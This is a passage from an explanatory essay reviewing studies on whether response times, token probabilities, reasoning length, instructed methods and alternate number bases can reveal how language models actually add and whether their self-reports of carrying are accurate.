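An outsider usually can't tell from response time which loop a token exited after. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, point out that the Ouro models run all four loops for every token, even after it has "exited", because later tokens may need the results. The exit point also hardly varies, since almost all tokens exit after the second or third loop, usually the same one as the token before.

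Schwethelm and colleagues built a system that actually skips the unused loops. But in one of its modes, finished tokens wait for every other token in the batch, so an easy sum could be slow because another user's request was hard. Someone running a looped model on their own machine could avoid this problem by reading the loop count directly, but that would no longer be a test from the outside.

### Slower wrong answers

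Response times can easily suggest humanlike hesitation. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial systems 1,766 multiple-choice questions on dental surgery. GPT-4o took a median of 0.2 seconds per question whether its answer was right or wrong. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, took 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong.

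Output length can account for both results. The researchers asked for a table of answers with no explanations so that response time would reflect internal reasoning speed instead of verbosity. GPT-4o therefore wrote about the same amount every time, but o3 writes hidden reasoning before it answers, and the instruction did not control the length of that reasoning. If o3 produced 100 tokens per second (an invented figure), 50 extra tokens of reasoning would explain the whole half second. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest that o3 extends its reasoning when its first attempts fail, but they did not count the tokens. The explanation is plausible because *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong responses were significantly longer than right ones in all four combinations of model and question set it examined.

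The times are also less precise than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues sent the questions in groups of ten and timed each group. Right and wrong answers in the same group therefore share one measurement, which probably hides some of the difference between individual questions. Because the 1,766 times come from only about 177 measurements, a statistical test that counts each question separately will overstate the certainty.

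Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, timed questions one at a time and also found that all four reasoning models they tested took longer when they answered wrongly. The gap was largest for Grok 4, with medians of 24 seconds for right answers and 94 for wrong ones. These times include queuing, network delays and possibly web searches. Much of Grok's gap may also come from questions with a figure, which took it far longer than text-only questions (134 seconds against 17). Based on its accuracy scores, these questions accounted for 62% of its wrong answers but only 31% of its right ones.

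The amount of reasoning can greatly change response time even when the questions stay the same. In one set of tests in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median delay before its first token was 0.9 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the highest. For reasoning models, response time is therefore mostly a noisy measure of how much the model writes. The *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) uses the length of the reasoning where a psychological model would use response time.

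### The runner-up digit

Token probabilities are more promising for the answer-only condition. Before it writes a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities can differ widely between two correct answers, since the model may have given the right digit 99.9% in one case and 60% in the other.

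The second most likely digit can show what the model was uncertain about. In 256+142=398, a model that writes one digit per token has to choose between 3 and 4 for the first digit before it writes the rest. If it gives 70% to 3 and 28% to 4, its answer will usually be right, but the probabilities suggest it had not fully determined whether the tens column would carry into the hundreds.

Different procedures should produce uncertainty on different sums. The table shows which digit, if any, should be a likely alternative to the first digit of the answer under each procedure. The graded estimate is the noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues proposed. The last column describes a model that adds column by column, sometimes with uncertainty about whether to include a carry.

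| Sum | Tens digits add to | One-column lookahead | Graded estimate | Column method with unreliable carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252+163=415 | 11 | None | None | 3 |
| 246+155=401 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 256+142=398 | 9 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 341+162=503 | 10 | None | 4 | 4 |

The three procedures predict different patterns over these four types of sum, even if the model gets every answer right. No published study appears to have run this comparison. It has to use the first digit, because once the model has written the 4 in 401, it can be confident about the 0 and the 1 however uncertain it was before. It also assumes that uncertainty inside the network shows up in its output probabilities. A model that overlooked a carry would give the wrong digit with high confidence, and the second most likely digit would not help identify the procedure.

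Singh and Strouse looked at probabilities when they studied GPT-3.5's addition errors, using an interface that returned the five most likely tokens. Whenever the answer was off by one, the correct token was the runner-up. They measured uncertainty with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and *H* is 0 when the model is certain. Only five probabilities were available, so the calculated values are lower bounds. Entropy was about 0.45 for the off-by-one errors, roughly equivalent to an 84% to 16% split between two tokens, and about 0.03 for correct answers to the same kinds of problem. The errors were close calls between two neighboring numbers, as we would expect if the model was uncertain about the carry.

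The probabilities also showed that some correct answers were probably guesses, which the answers alone would not reveal. On the problems without commas where a final carry lengthened the answer, GPT-3.5 was usually wrong, and its entropy was nearly the same when it was right (2.06) as when it was wrong (2.07). That is equivalent to choosing among about eight equally likely tokens.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) measured a model's confidence by the gap in probability between its two most likely answers, and found that this gap was related to human response times on the same problems. But the gap doesn't measure how much computation the model did, because a model could give two digits similar probabilities after very little computation, or strongly favor one after a great deal.

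### Two ways to add on a circle

Output scores have helped to distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 10+3 is 1). Many of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, but they added the points in different ways.

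In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. Each algorithm gives every possible answer *c* a score, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

*a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle that corresponds to a step of 1. For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is zero, so the Clock score is always 1. The Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, where *w* is 30 degrees, the Pizza score is 1 for 4+4, 0.5 for 2+6 and 0 for 1+7, although the answer is 8 each time. For 1+7, the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is at the center and belongs to no slice. The trained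 networks compensated for this by combining several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both had perfect accuracy, so their answers alone could not distinguish them. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network, whose scores depended heavily on the difference, and 0.85 for the Clock network.

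An interface that returned only the top two probabilities might be enough to see this pattern, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the underlying scores. With a single circle, the right answer's lead over its neighbor would stay constant under Clock but shrink under Pizza as the numbers moved toward opposite sides of the circle.

But Zhong and colleagues relied on much more than output scores. They inspected the networks' representations of the numbers to check that they formed circles. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in each number's representation. These changes have symmetric effects in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock algorithm. Finally, they rebuilt the networks with one circle at a time. All of these methods require internal access, as did the earlier work that identified the Clock algorithm.

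When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Clock network, the correct answer's score varied with the sum of the two numbers, which the formula does not predict. They suspect that the network's final step is imperfect. Without the internal evidence, a researcher might have taken this variation as a sign of a different algorithm. The study shows that output scores can help identify an algorithm, but it used tiny networks trained on one task that involves no carrying, so the result may not extend to a commercial model adding 36 and 59.

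### What can distort the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. The 2022 study of reasoning tasks describes language models as often "somewhat calibrated". The runner-up test can work even if a model is poorly calibrated, because it compares probabilities across sums and doesn't rely on their absolute values. The results would be misleading if calibration differed between the groups of sums. For example, if the sums with uncertain carries also contained rarer numbers, the model might be less confident for that reason alone.

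Probabilities also change with post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Dalton used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into token probabilities, and applied it just before the result in the written step 6+8+1=15. At every stage of training, the tool gave 14, the total without the carry, a higher probability than 15. The probabilities of 14 and 15 were 36.8% and 7.5% in the base model, and 3.0% and 1.2% in the final model. The probability of 14 fell to a twelfth of its original value, while its ratio to that of 15 only halved, from about 5 to 2.5. This is a single example, and these are not the output probabilities that an interface would return. But it suggests that researchers should compare sums within one version of a model and avoid comparing raw probabilities between versions.

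Reasoning models pose a further difficulty. If a model has already worked out 95 in its hidden reasoning, it only has to copy the number into its answer. It will then assign each digit a probability close to 1, however uncertain it was about the carry during its reasoning.

Some providers don't return token probabilities, but a researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times in fresh conversations, provided that the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In 100 trials, a runner-up token with a probability of 10% should appear about 10 times, give or take 3. One with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing, so this method can detect serious uncertainty about a carry but will often miss slight uncertainty.

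## Length of written reasoning as a measure of effort

Most models do the same amount of computation for every token, but they can do more on a hard problem by writing more before they answer. The length of this reasoning is easy to measure and, unlike response time, doesn't depend on how busy the server is. Researchers have compared it with human response times on several kinds of problem, including small sums with and without a carry.

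If a model really writes out its columns, the length should follow a rule much like the one Groen and Parkman proposed for children who count. For a sum with *n* columns and *c* carries, the number of tokens *L* would be roughly

*L* = *k* + *a* × *n* + *b* × *c*

where *k* is the text the model writes for any sum, *a* is the text per column and *b* is the extra text per carry. With invented values of 10, 12 and 5, the model would write 34 tokens for 32+51 and 39 for 36+59. A model that simply recalled each answer would write about the same amount for both. No published study appears to have fitted this equation to sums sorted by what the model said it did. The existing research asks a broader question, which is whether models write more on the problems that take people longer.

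### Human seconds and model tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. The published version covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations from a chain of comparisons, judging causes in short stories, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. The researchers timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

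*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with human response times, then repeated the comparison on five other reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and reached 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so within a typical task, length accounts for about a third of the variation in human times.

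The 0.97 correlation is more striking but has less to do with addition. It compares only seven averages, one per task. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models and ARC the most, which helps to produce a high correlation. But each set of arithmetic problems contributes a single point, so a model could write the same amount for every sum without lowering the correlation.

The within-task results are therefore the relevant ones. The arithmetic set had 84 problems in digits and 84 in words, and 60 people worked on them. Hu and Wang gave the arithmetic problems and every other task except ARC to two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. All their within-task correlations were positive and statistically significant, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. With 84 problems, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to reach the significance level they report, so the arithmetic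 correlations must lie between about 0.28 and 0.91.

Even a high correlation between human response time and the length of a model's reasoning on arithmetic could simply reflect the length of the problems. Problems differ in how many numbers they contain and how many digits each number has. People take longer to read a longer problem, and a model needs more tokens to restate it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured this effect on a different task, in which 120 people chose the better of two explanations for a short story. Problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. After Arthur controlled for it, the correlations between response time and reasoning length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models. The relationship therefore held on that task, but a raw correlation would have partly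 reflected problem length.

The data that de Varda and colleagues released contain about ten human attempts at each arithmetic problem, and the correlations use the average times. Like the averages in Siegler's study, these may mix several strategies, so a model's token count can match an average without matching any procedure a person used.

### Three letters and three replies

The study drew three critical letters in *PNAS*, where it was published, and its authors answered each one. The critics made different objections, and some matter more than others for self-reports about addition.

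Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argued that reasoning models may write more on harder problems without doing more useful work, because they learn from data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations. To test this, the critics changed how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, including a condition with no written reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The critics also compared 12 sums with one- and two-digit numbers. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model wrote a similar number of tokens for both.

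The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the reasoning can't lower accuracy on a task the model can answer at once, however closely the length of that reasoning followed difficulty. But the same result raises a problem for treating the reasoning as an account of how the model got the answer. Unlike a child who has to count up from 6 to reach 9, a model that is equally accurate with and without its written steps doesn't need them, so they may describe only one of the ways it can reach the answer. The model could still use a written carry when there is one, as Dalton's experiments on Olmo suggest.

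In their reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and reflects several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. They answered the complaint about long traces for trivial sums such as 2+2 by arguing that length still grows with complexity from a low starting point. Opening text of a fixed length in such traces is harmless in principle, since it only raises *k* in the equation above. But if its length varies from one sum to the next, the effect of a carry is harder to detect.

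The second letter, by Yueqing Hu, who later wrote the study with Wang, questioned whether written reasoning is faithful to the model's computation, since it may help the model by shaping what it writes next without representing the calculation that leads to the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the text can predict human effort even if the text isn't faithful, just as people's spoken accounts of their thinking need not faithfully reflect it. De Varda had already told MIT News that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the computation probably doesn't happen in language.

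That reply is reasonable for their purpose, but it concedes the point that matters here. Someone checking "I carried the 1" wants to know whether the model carried, and a trace can have the right length for a sum with a carry even if its lines played no part in the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used trained probes to detect when a model had settled on its final answer, and found that models often kept writing reasoning afterward, though how often depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, so in the extreme case about two thirds of the length wasn't needed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes similar doubts among other researchers. Testing directly whether the steps matter requires editing them, not just counting tokens.

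The third critic, Dujmović, argued that similar behavior doesn't imply a similar mechanism. A bird and a car may both take longer on the same journeys, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel. De Varda and colleagues answered that the match between people and models is an empirical fact worth explaining. They placed it at the rational level, which concerns how much effort any efficient solver should spend on a problem, instead of the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps the solver takes.

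Dujmović's objection seems decisive for self-reports, and the reply more or less accepts it. "I added the ones and carried the 1" is a claim about an algorithm, but a match at the rational level is compatible with two-path addition, a memorized table or any other method that takes more effort on sums that people find hard.

### Carries, operands and digits

Hu and Wang's study is the closest existing test of what reasoning length reveals about arithmetic, because it examines different sources of difficulty separately. They took four comparisons from the reply to Vankov and colleagues: addition against subtraction, sums without a carry against sums with one, two numbers against three, and one-digit numbers against two-digit ones. They made each comparison for problems written in digits and in words, in both GPT-OSS models, at low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, for a total of 48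 comparisons.

In 47 of the 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the version that takes people longer. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which wrote very slightly less for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers when the problem was in words, a difference well within chance.

The 48 comparisons are far from independent. The effort setting hardly affected length on arithmetic, so they are little more than 16 comparisons made three times, and those 16 come from two related models on the same set of problems. If the direction of each comparison were a coin toss, 16 out of 16 would happen once in 65,536 tries. If the two models are treated as one, the result is 8 out of 8, which would happen once in 256. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than 47 of 48 independent comparisons would be.

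The directions of these differences provide little evidence about which procedure the model used. Adding three numbers takes two additions under almost any method, and the model also has to restate an extra number. Two-digit numbers are longer than one-digit numbers when written in words ("thirty-six" versus "six"). The comparisons could therefore have come out this way whether the model added in columns, recalled intermediate sums or wrote down an answer it already had, so the likelihood ratio between these procedures is close to 1.

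Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B used about the same number of tokens for one- and two-digit sums, while Hu and Wang found that the same model used more for two-digit sums. They could both be right if the increase is small but consistent, because Vankov and colleagues looked at only 12 problems and expected "many more tokens", whereas Hu and Wang counted any increase as agreement. But if the model used the column method and wrote one line per column, its working should be about twice as long for a two-digit sum as for a one-digit sum, excluding the fixed opening.

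### The effect of a carry

The carry comparison is the most useful of the four because a carry adds a step without adding a digit to the problem, but its results were also the least clear. People took significantly longer on carry problems written in digits (*p* = .007) but not on those written in words (*p* = .26). When Hu and Wang combined the two models, the extra length of reasoning on carry problems fell short of significance in both formats, at about *p* = .08 for digits and above .23 for words. GPT-OSS-120B alone wrote significantly more on carry problems in digits at every effort setting.

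Hu and Wang consider the difference between formats an important parallel. They argue that a model that merely wrote more when a problem looked hard would not reproduce such a detail, especially one that the larger model matches better than the smaller one.

This argument depends on the human difference being real, and the reported figures don't establish that. An effect can be significant in one format and not in the other even when the two effects don't reliably differ. The human carry effect was 2.8 times its standard error in digits and 1.1 times in words. If the two estimates are independent and about equally precise, the gap between them is about 1.2 times its own standard error, which chance would often produce. The models may be reproducing a pattern that doesn't exist in people.

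Sums with carries also contain larger digits. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the 45 that produce a carry have an average total of 12.7, while the other 55 average 6. The problem-size effect could therefore explain some of the extra time people took, and a model might likewise write more about less familiar numbers. Hu and Wang don't report matching the two groups for size. Their result supports the claim that GPT-OSS-120B writes more on sums with carries, but it doesn't show that the extra text is about carrying.

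A better comparison would use two sums with the same total, such as 36+59 and 41+54, and look at where the extra tokens appear. A carry that adds text only in the line for the next column fits a written column method, while extra text at the end, where the model checks its answer, may just reflect lower confidence in the answer.

### An effort setting that hardly changed the effort

Hu and Wang mainly tested whether the match with human times depends on how much effort the model is told to use, and found that it did not. Averaged across tasks, the correlations were almost identical at the three effort settings, and the ranking of tasks by length of reasoning stayed the same.

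But the setting had very little effect on how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they wrote about as much on average at high effort as at low effort (a ratio of about 1.0). Hu and Wang had warned that if this happened, finding the same correlation at every setting would be uninformative. They then suggested that the setting may act only as a ceiling on length, with training having already fixed how the model divides its effort among problems. A ceiling would have no effect if the reasoning for a short sum never reached it, but a setting that failed to work for some other reason would also have no effect, and the arithmetic data are consistent with both explanations.

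Their statistical test was inconclusive too. It favored the hypothesis of no change over the alternative by a factor of about 2.4, below the 3 they took as moderate evidence. On arithmetic, the models saw nearly the same conditions three times, so the stability there proves little. A proper test would force a change in length, for example by asking for working in no more than 20 tokens and then in at least 200. It would then check whether sums with carries still take more text, although forcing the length would also change the task.

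### Models that learned to write long reasoning by imitation

Training can change how closely the length of a model's reasoning follows a problem's difficulty, even when the answers stay right. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and six smaller models distilled from it. They compared these with the same six models before distillation, using the same tasks as Hu and Wang.

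The average correlation between reasoning length and human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the distilled models. It was 0.53 for the models the distilled ones started from, which the researchers only asked to think step by step. The distilled models wrote long reasoning and averaged about 98% accuracy in both formats, but the length of their reasoning was a poorer guide to what people find difficult.

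This counts against the simplest version of the explanation Vankov and colleagues proposed. If imitating longer demonstrations on harder problems were enough, models that imitated DeepSeek-R1 should have inherited its pattern. Their small size doesn't explain why they didn't, because the starting models were just as small. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers counted the whole response for the starting models but only the reasoning before the answer for the distilled ones.

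Hu and colleagues explain the fall by what they call a linear inflation law, under which distillation multiplies length by about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. But a constant multiplier alone would have left the starting models' correlation at 0.53, because the correlations use the logarithm of length, and multiplying every length by the same number only adds a constant to every logarithm. The multiplier must therefore have varied from problem to problem in a way that had little to do with human difficulty. The figure of 2.44 comes from average length divided by accuracy, so it can't show that variation.

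A model doesn't need special training in reasoning to show the pattern. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 0.56 in the same study, not far below DeepSeek-R1. On Arthur's story problems, V3 scored 0.20 and R1 scored 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whatever makes length follow difficulty seems to be present in ordinary step-by-step answers, perhaps because harder problems give a model more to write about.

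Someone testing a commercial model from outside may not know whether it learned from another model's reasoning. Given the distillation result, a weak relationship between carries and length could reflect that training, so the absence of a carry effect would be poor evidence that the model hadn't written out a carry. Where the provider shows the reasoning text, the tester could find out much faster by reading it.

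### More text when the answer is wrong

Earlier studies found that models write longer responses when they are wrong, but they also tend to be wrong more often on harder questions. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang reanalyzed the data from de Varda and colleagues by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were shorter. If the analysis used natural logarithms, successful attempts were about 27% longer for people and 24% shorter for models.

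People who fail may have given up early, whereas a model that is stuck can keep writing. Wang found support for this in the models' ARC attempts. Failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt than successful attempts of the same length.

The contrast doesn't hold for every type of problem. On the problems about causes, the models showed the same pattern, but the difference in people was too small to be statistically reliable. On the relational problems, successful attempts were longer in both people and models, though each model got only a few wrong. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the comparison within a problem is between models that succeeded and models that failed, and a wordy model that often fails could produce some of the difference. Wang also analyzed models individually, controlling for difficulty, and found that failed attempts on the ARC puzzles were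 longer in all four models with enough data.

The arithmetic problems in that data could not test the finding, because every reasoning model solved all of them. The finding still matters for interpreting length on longer sums, where models do make mistakes. The equation at the start of this section assigns every token to a column, a carry or a fixed opening. Actual reasoning may also include hesitation, a second attempt or a check by subtraction. If these are more common when there is a carry, *b* will be too high, and if they vary at random, they will hide the effect. Counting only the text up to the first statement of the answer would remove much of the checking.

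Length also varies between attempts at the same problem. Arthur found that averaging several attempts, with the models' usual amount of randomness, raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55. The average took 19 attempts to stabilize for that model and 8 for DeepSeek-R1. Averaging is useful for measuring how hard a problem is but not for checking reports, because a model may write out columns on one attempt and split 59 into 60−1 on the next. Each attempt has to be compared with its own report, as in Siegler's study. A researcher can still run each sum 20 times if the model describes its method after every run and the runs are sorted by description before averaging.

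### When the reasoning is the report

Siegler's method requires a signature that is independent of the report, and reasoning length often isn't. Suppose a model writes "6+9=15, carry 1" and "3+5+1=9" before answering 95. Those lines describe the method as well as being part of the working. They are longer than the lines for 32+51 because they mention a carry, so the extra length only confirms that the model mentioned one. A model that reached 95 by two paths and then wrote the same lines would produce reasoning of the same length.

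The same goes for a report the model gives afterward, since the model can base it on its own written reasoning. If the provider shows that reasoning, anyone can check whether the model wrote the ones column first, instead of inferring it from the number of tokens.

Length is more useful when the provider hides the reasoning and discloses only how many tokens it took, because the count then gives the researcher evidence from outside the model's report. Suppose a model does several hundred sums in separate conversations, and says that it worked through the columns on some and knew the answer at once on others. The token count should rise by a steady amount for each column and each carry in the first group, and stay nearly flat in the second. If it rises just as steeply in both, at least some of the reports are probably wrong about what the model wrote. This test would be close to Siegler's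 design, but would measure tokens instead of seconds.

Even a clear success there would validate only a claim about the hidden text. The line "6+9=15" has the same length however the network arrives at the 15. The answer-only condition has no such lines to count, and 36+59 and 41+54 both produce 95, even though only the first sum requires a carry.

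## Experiments that change the instructions, the number base or the written steps

Sums with carries contain larger digits than sums without them, so a researcher who only observes a model can't be sure whether the carries or the larger digits make it write more or err more. The researcher can avoid much of this problem by keeping the sum the same, changing one sentence in the prompt and comparing the answers. If the answers differ more than they do across repeated runs of the same prompt, the changed sentence caused the difference.

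These experiments need no access to the model's internals, and they work better on language models than on people. A researcher can give a model the same sum hundreds of times under every condition because each fresh conversation starts without memory of the last, whereas a person who has just solved 36+59 may remember the answer. The main difficulty is that changing one sentence in the prompt can alter several things at once, such as the method and the amount of working.

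### Telling a model how to add

Psychologists use the choice/no-choice method to compare trials in which people choose their own strategy with trials in which the strategy is assigned. The method is easy to adapt to language models. The researcher gives a model the same sums under three conditions, with no instruction, with an instruction to add in columns, and with an instruction to round one number and then correct the result. For 36+59, rounding gives 36+60 = 96, and subtracting 1 gives 95. Losing the carry in column addition would produce 85, while forgetting the correction after rounding would produce 96 and correcting in the wrong direction would produce 97. After each answer, the researcher asks the model how it got the result.

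The results would bear on the model's claim that it added in columns when it was free to choose:

| Errors in the free condition | What they suggest about the claim |
|---|---|
| Like those under the column instruction, unlike those under the rounding instruction | It is probably true, unless another method makes the same errors |
| Like those under the rounding instruction only | It is probably false |
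| Unlike those in either instructed condition | The model probably used some other method |
| The same in all three conditions | The instructions probably didn't change how the model adds |

The last result would be especially useful in the answer-only condition, where nobody can see whether the model followed the instruction. Suppose the model makes the same errors under both instructions but says it used columns after one and rounding after the other. At least one of those reports is probably false, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing how the model adds.

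A similar design would work for multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes three methods with different typical errors: working in columns, splitting a number into parts, and rounding and correcting. Rounding turns 49×51 into 50² − 1 = 2,499, so forgetting the correction would give 2,500. However, the study looks for each model's preferred method by examining its internal representations, not by instruction alone.

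Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, came close to the instructed design for addition. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on sums of increasing length, with written reasoning switched on and usually 200 sums per length. They compared the models' accuracy with a formula built on the idea that small errors in a model's attention to the text accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong digit. The formula has two adjustable values: a noise rate *r*, and *q*, roughly the number of different ways an answer can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

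accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the number of digits. With an invented *r* of 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at 10 digits, 92% at 20 and 46% at 40. Because *r* and *q* must stay the same at every length, the formula should fit badly if a model changes its method as the numbers grow.

The formula fitted Flash and DeepSeek-R1 but failed completely for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods at different lengths, so they told all three models to split each number into a list of digits, process the lists by a fixed procedure and write out every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to use a familiar routine. With these instructions, the formula fitted Pro's accuracy too.

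If they are right, a general statement by Pro such as "I add column by column" would be false for at least some lengths. But the instruction may have helped for a simpler reason. Splitting each number into a list of digits could prevent misalignments, in which a model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways, without changing how the model adds. In the test by Bie and colleagues, more than 90% of Pro's mistakes were either misalignments or close-carry errors. The formula also fits accuracy on reversing lists and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so a good fit doesn't show that a model adds in any particular way. Comparing the kinds of error would help more than comparing accuracy. If the lists merely keep the numbers aligned, the instruction should remove misalignments and leave the other errors mostly unchanged.

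Telling a model which method to use usually makes it write more, which can raise accuracy by itself. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right at the highest reasoning setting and 76.6% at the lowest. A fair comparison would therefore let the model write about the same amount in every condition.

### Adding in another base

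The column method works the same way in any number base, except that columns carry at a different value. Base 11 has an extra digit for ten, usually written A, and a column carries when it reaches 11. To add 36 and 59 in base 11, a person adds 6 and 9 to get fifteen, which is one eleven and 4, so they write 4 and carry 1. The next column is 3+5+1 = 9, so the answer is 94. A model that relies on memorized base-10 sums would answer 95.

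Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. They ran every problem with and without a request to think step by step. They also checked whether the models understood each base by asking which number comes next (in base 11, 40 follows 3A). GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got these percentages right:

| Base | No request for steps | Asked for steps | Next number |
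|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the base correctly, but it got most base-11 sums wrong unless it was asked to write out its steps, and even with steps it got many wrong. Much of what it used for ordinary addition therefore didn't transfer to base 11. This is evidence against the idea that it applied a general carrying rule and could simply change 10 to 11.

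The base-8 scores bear more directly on self-reports. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time when it wasn't asked for steps but only 60% when it was. If it had reached its quick answers by the procedure it wrote out, writing out the steps shouldn't have lowered its accuracy so much. Google's PaLM-2, another of the models, fell from 98.7% to 82.2% on ordinary base-10 sums when asked for steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model may have memorized answers without learning how to derive them, or that the request may lead it to overcomplicate an easy problem. Either way, the written steps poorly describe how the model reached its quick answers.

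### Missing method or missing practice

Many people who truthfully say that they carried the 1 in 36+59 would make mistakes in base 11. They know by heart that 6+9 is 15, but they would have to work out that 15 is 11+4. Wu and colleagues accept that some bases may be harder than others. They suspect that people would also do worse in an unfamiliar base if they had to hurry, but not necessarily if they had enough time to think and revise.

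GPT-4's scores fit the idea that it lacked practice. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Worked examples also helped a great deal. With 16 of them in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 86.9% in base 11 and from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9. There are more than 12,000 possible two-digit sums in base 11, so 16 examples can't have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must have been able to follow a general procedure once the examples showed it how. (A single example lowered its base-11 accuracy to 25.7%, perhaps because of the unfamiliar letter digit.)

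Wu and colleagues also interpret the change in accuracy with length as a sign of memorization. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy with written steps fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers in base 10, far too many for GPT-4 to have memorized every sum. It seems more likely that GPT-4 used a procedure it had learned mostly from base-10 examples.

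Research on later models gives more support to the practice explanation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models base-7 and base-10 problems with numbers of 1 to 10 digits, and 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right on only 8% of first attempts but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts.

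Luck can't explain that rise, because random guesses among the possible answers would solve only about 5% of the problems in 32 attempts. If every attempt had an 8% chance of success, the model would solve 1 − 0.92³² = 93% of the problems, which is close to the actual result. So the model seems to have had a workable method for nearly every problem but carried it out very unreliably. A researcher who gave it one attempt per problem could easily have concluded that it had no method.

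The first word of a model's reasoning can affect its performance. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) asked small reasoning models questions such as 6+3 in base 7 (the answer is 12). Forcing the models to begin with a word such as "Okay" raised their performance by up to 60%, because they then tended to write longer working with more checks. The models could already do the task but often didn't use the approach that worked.

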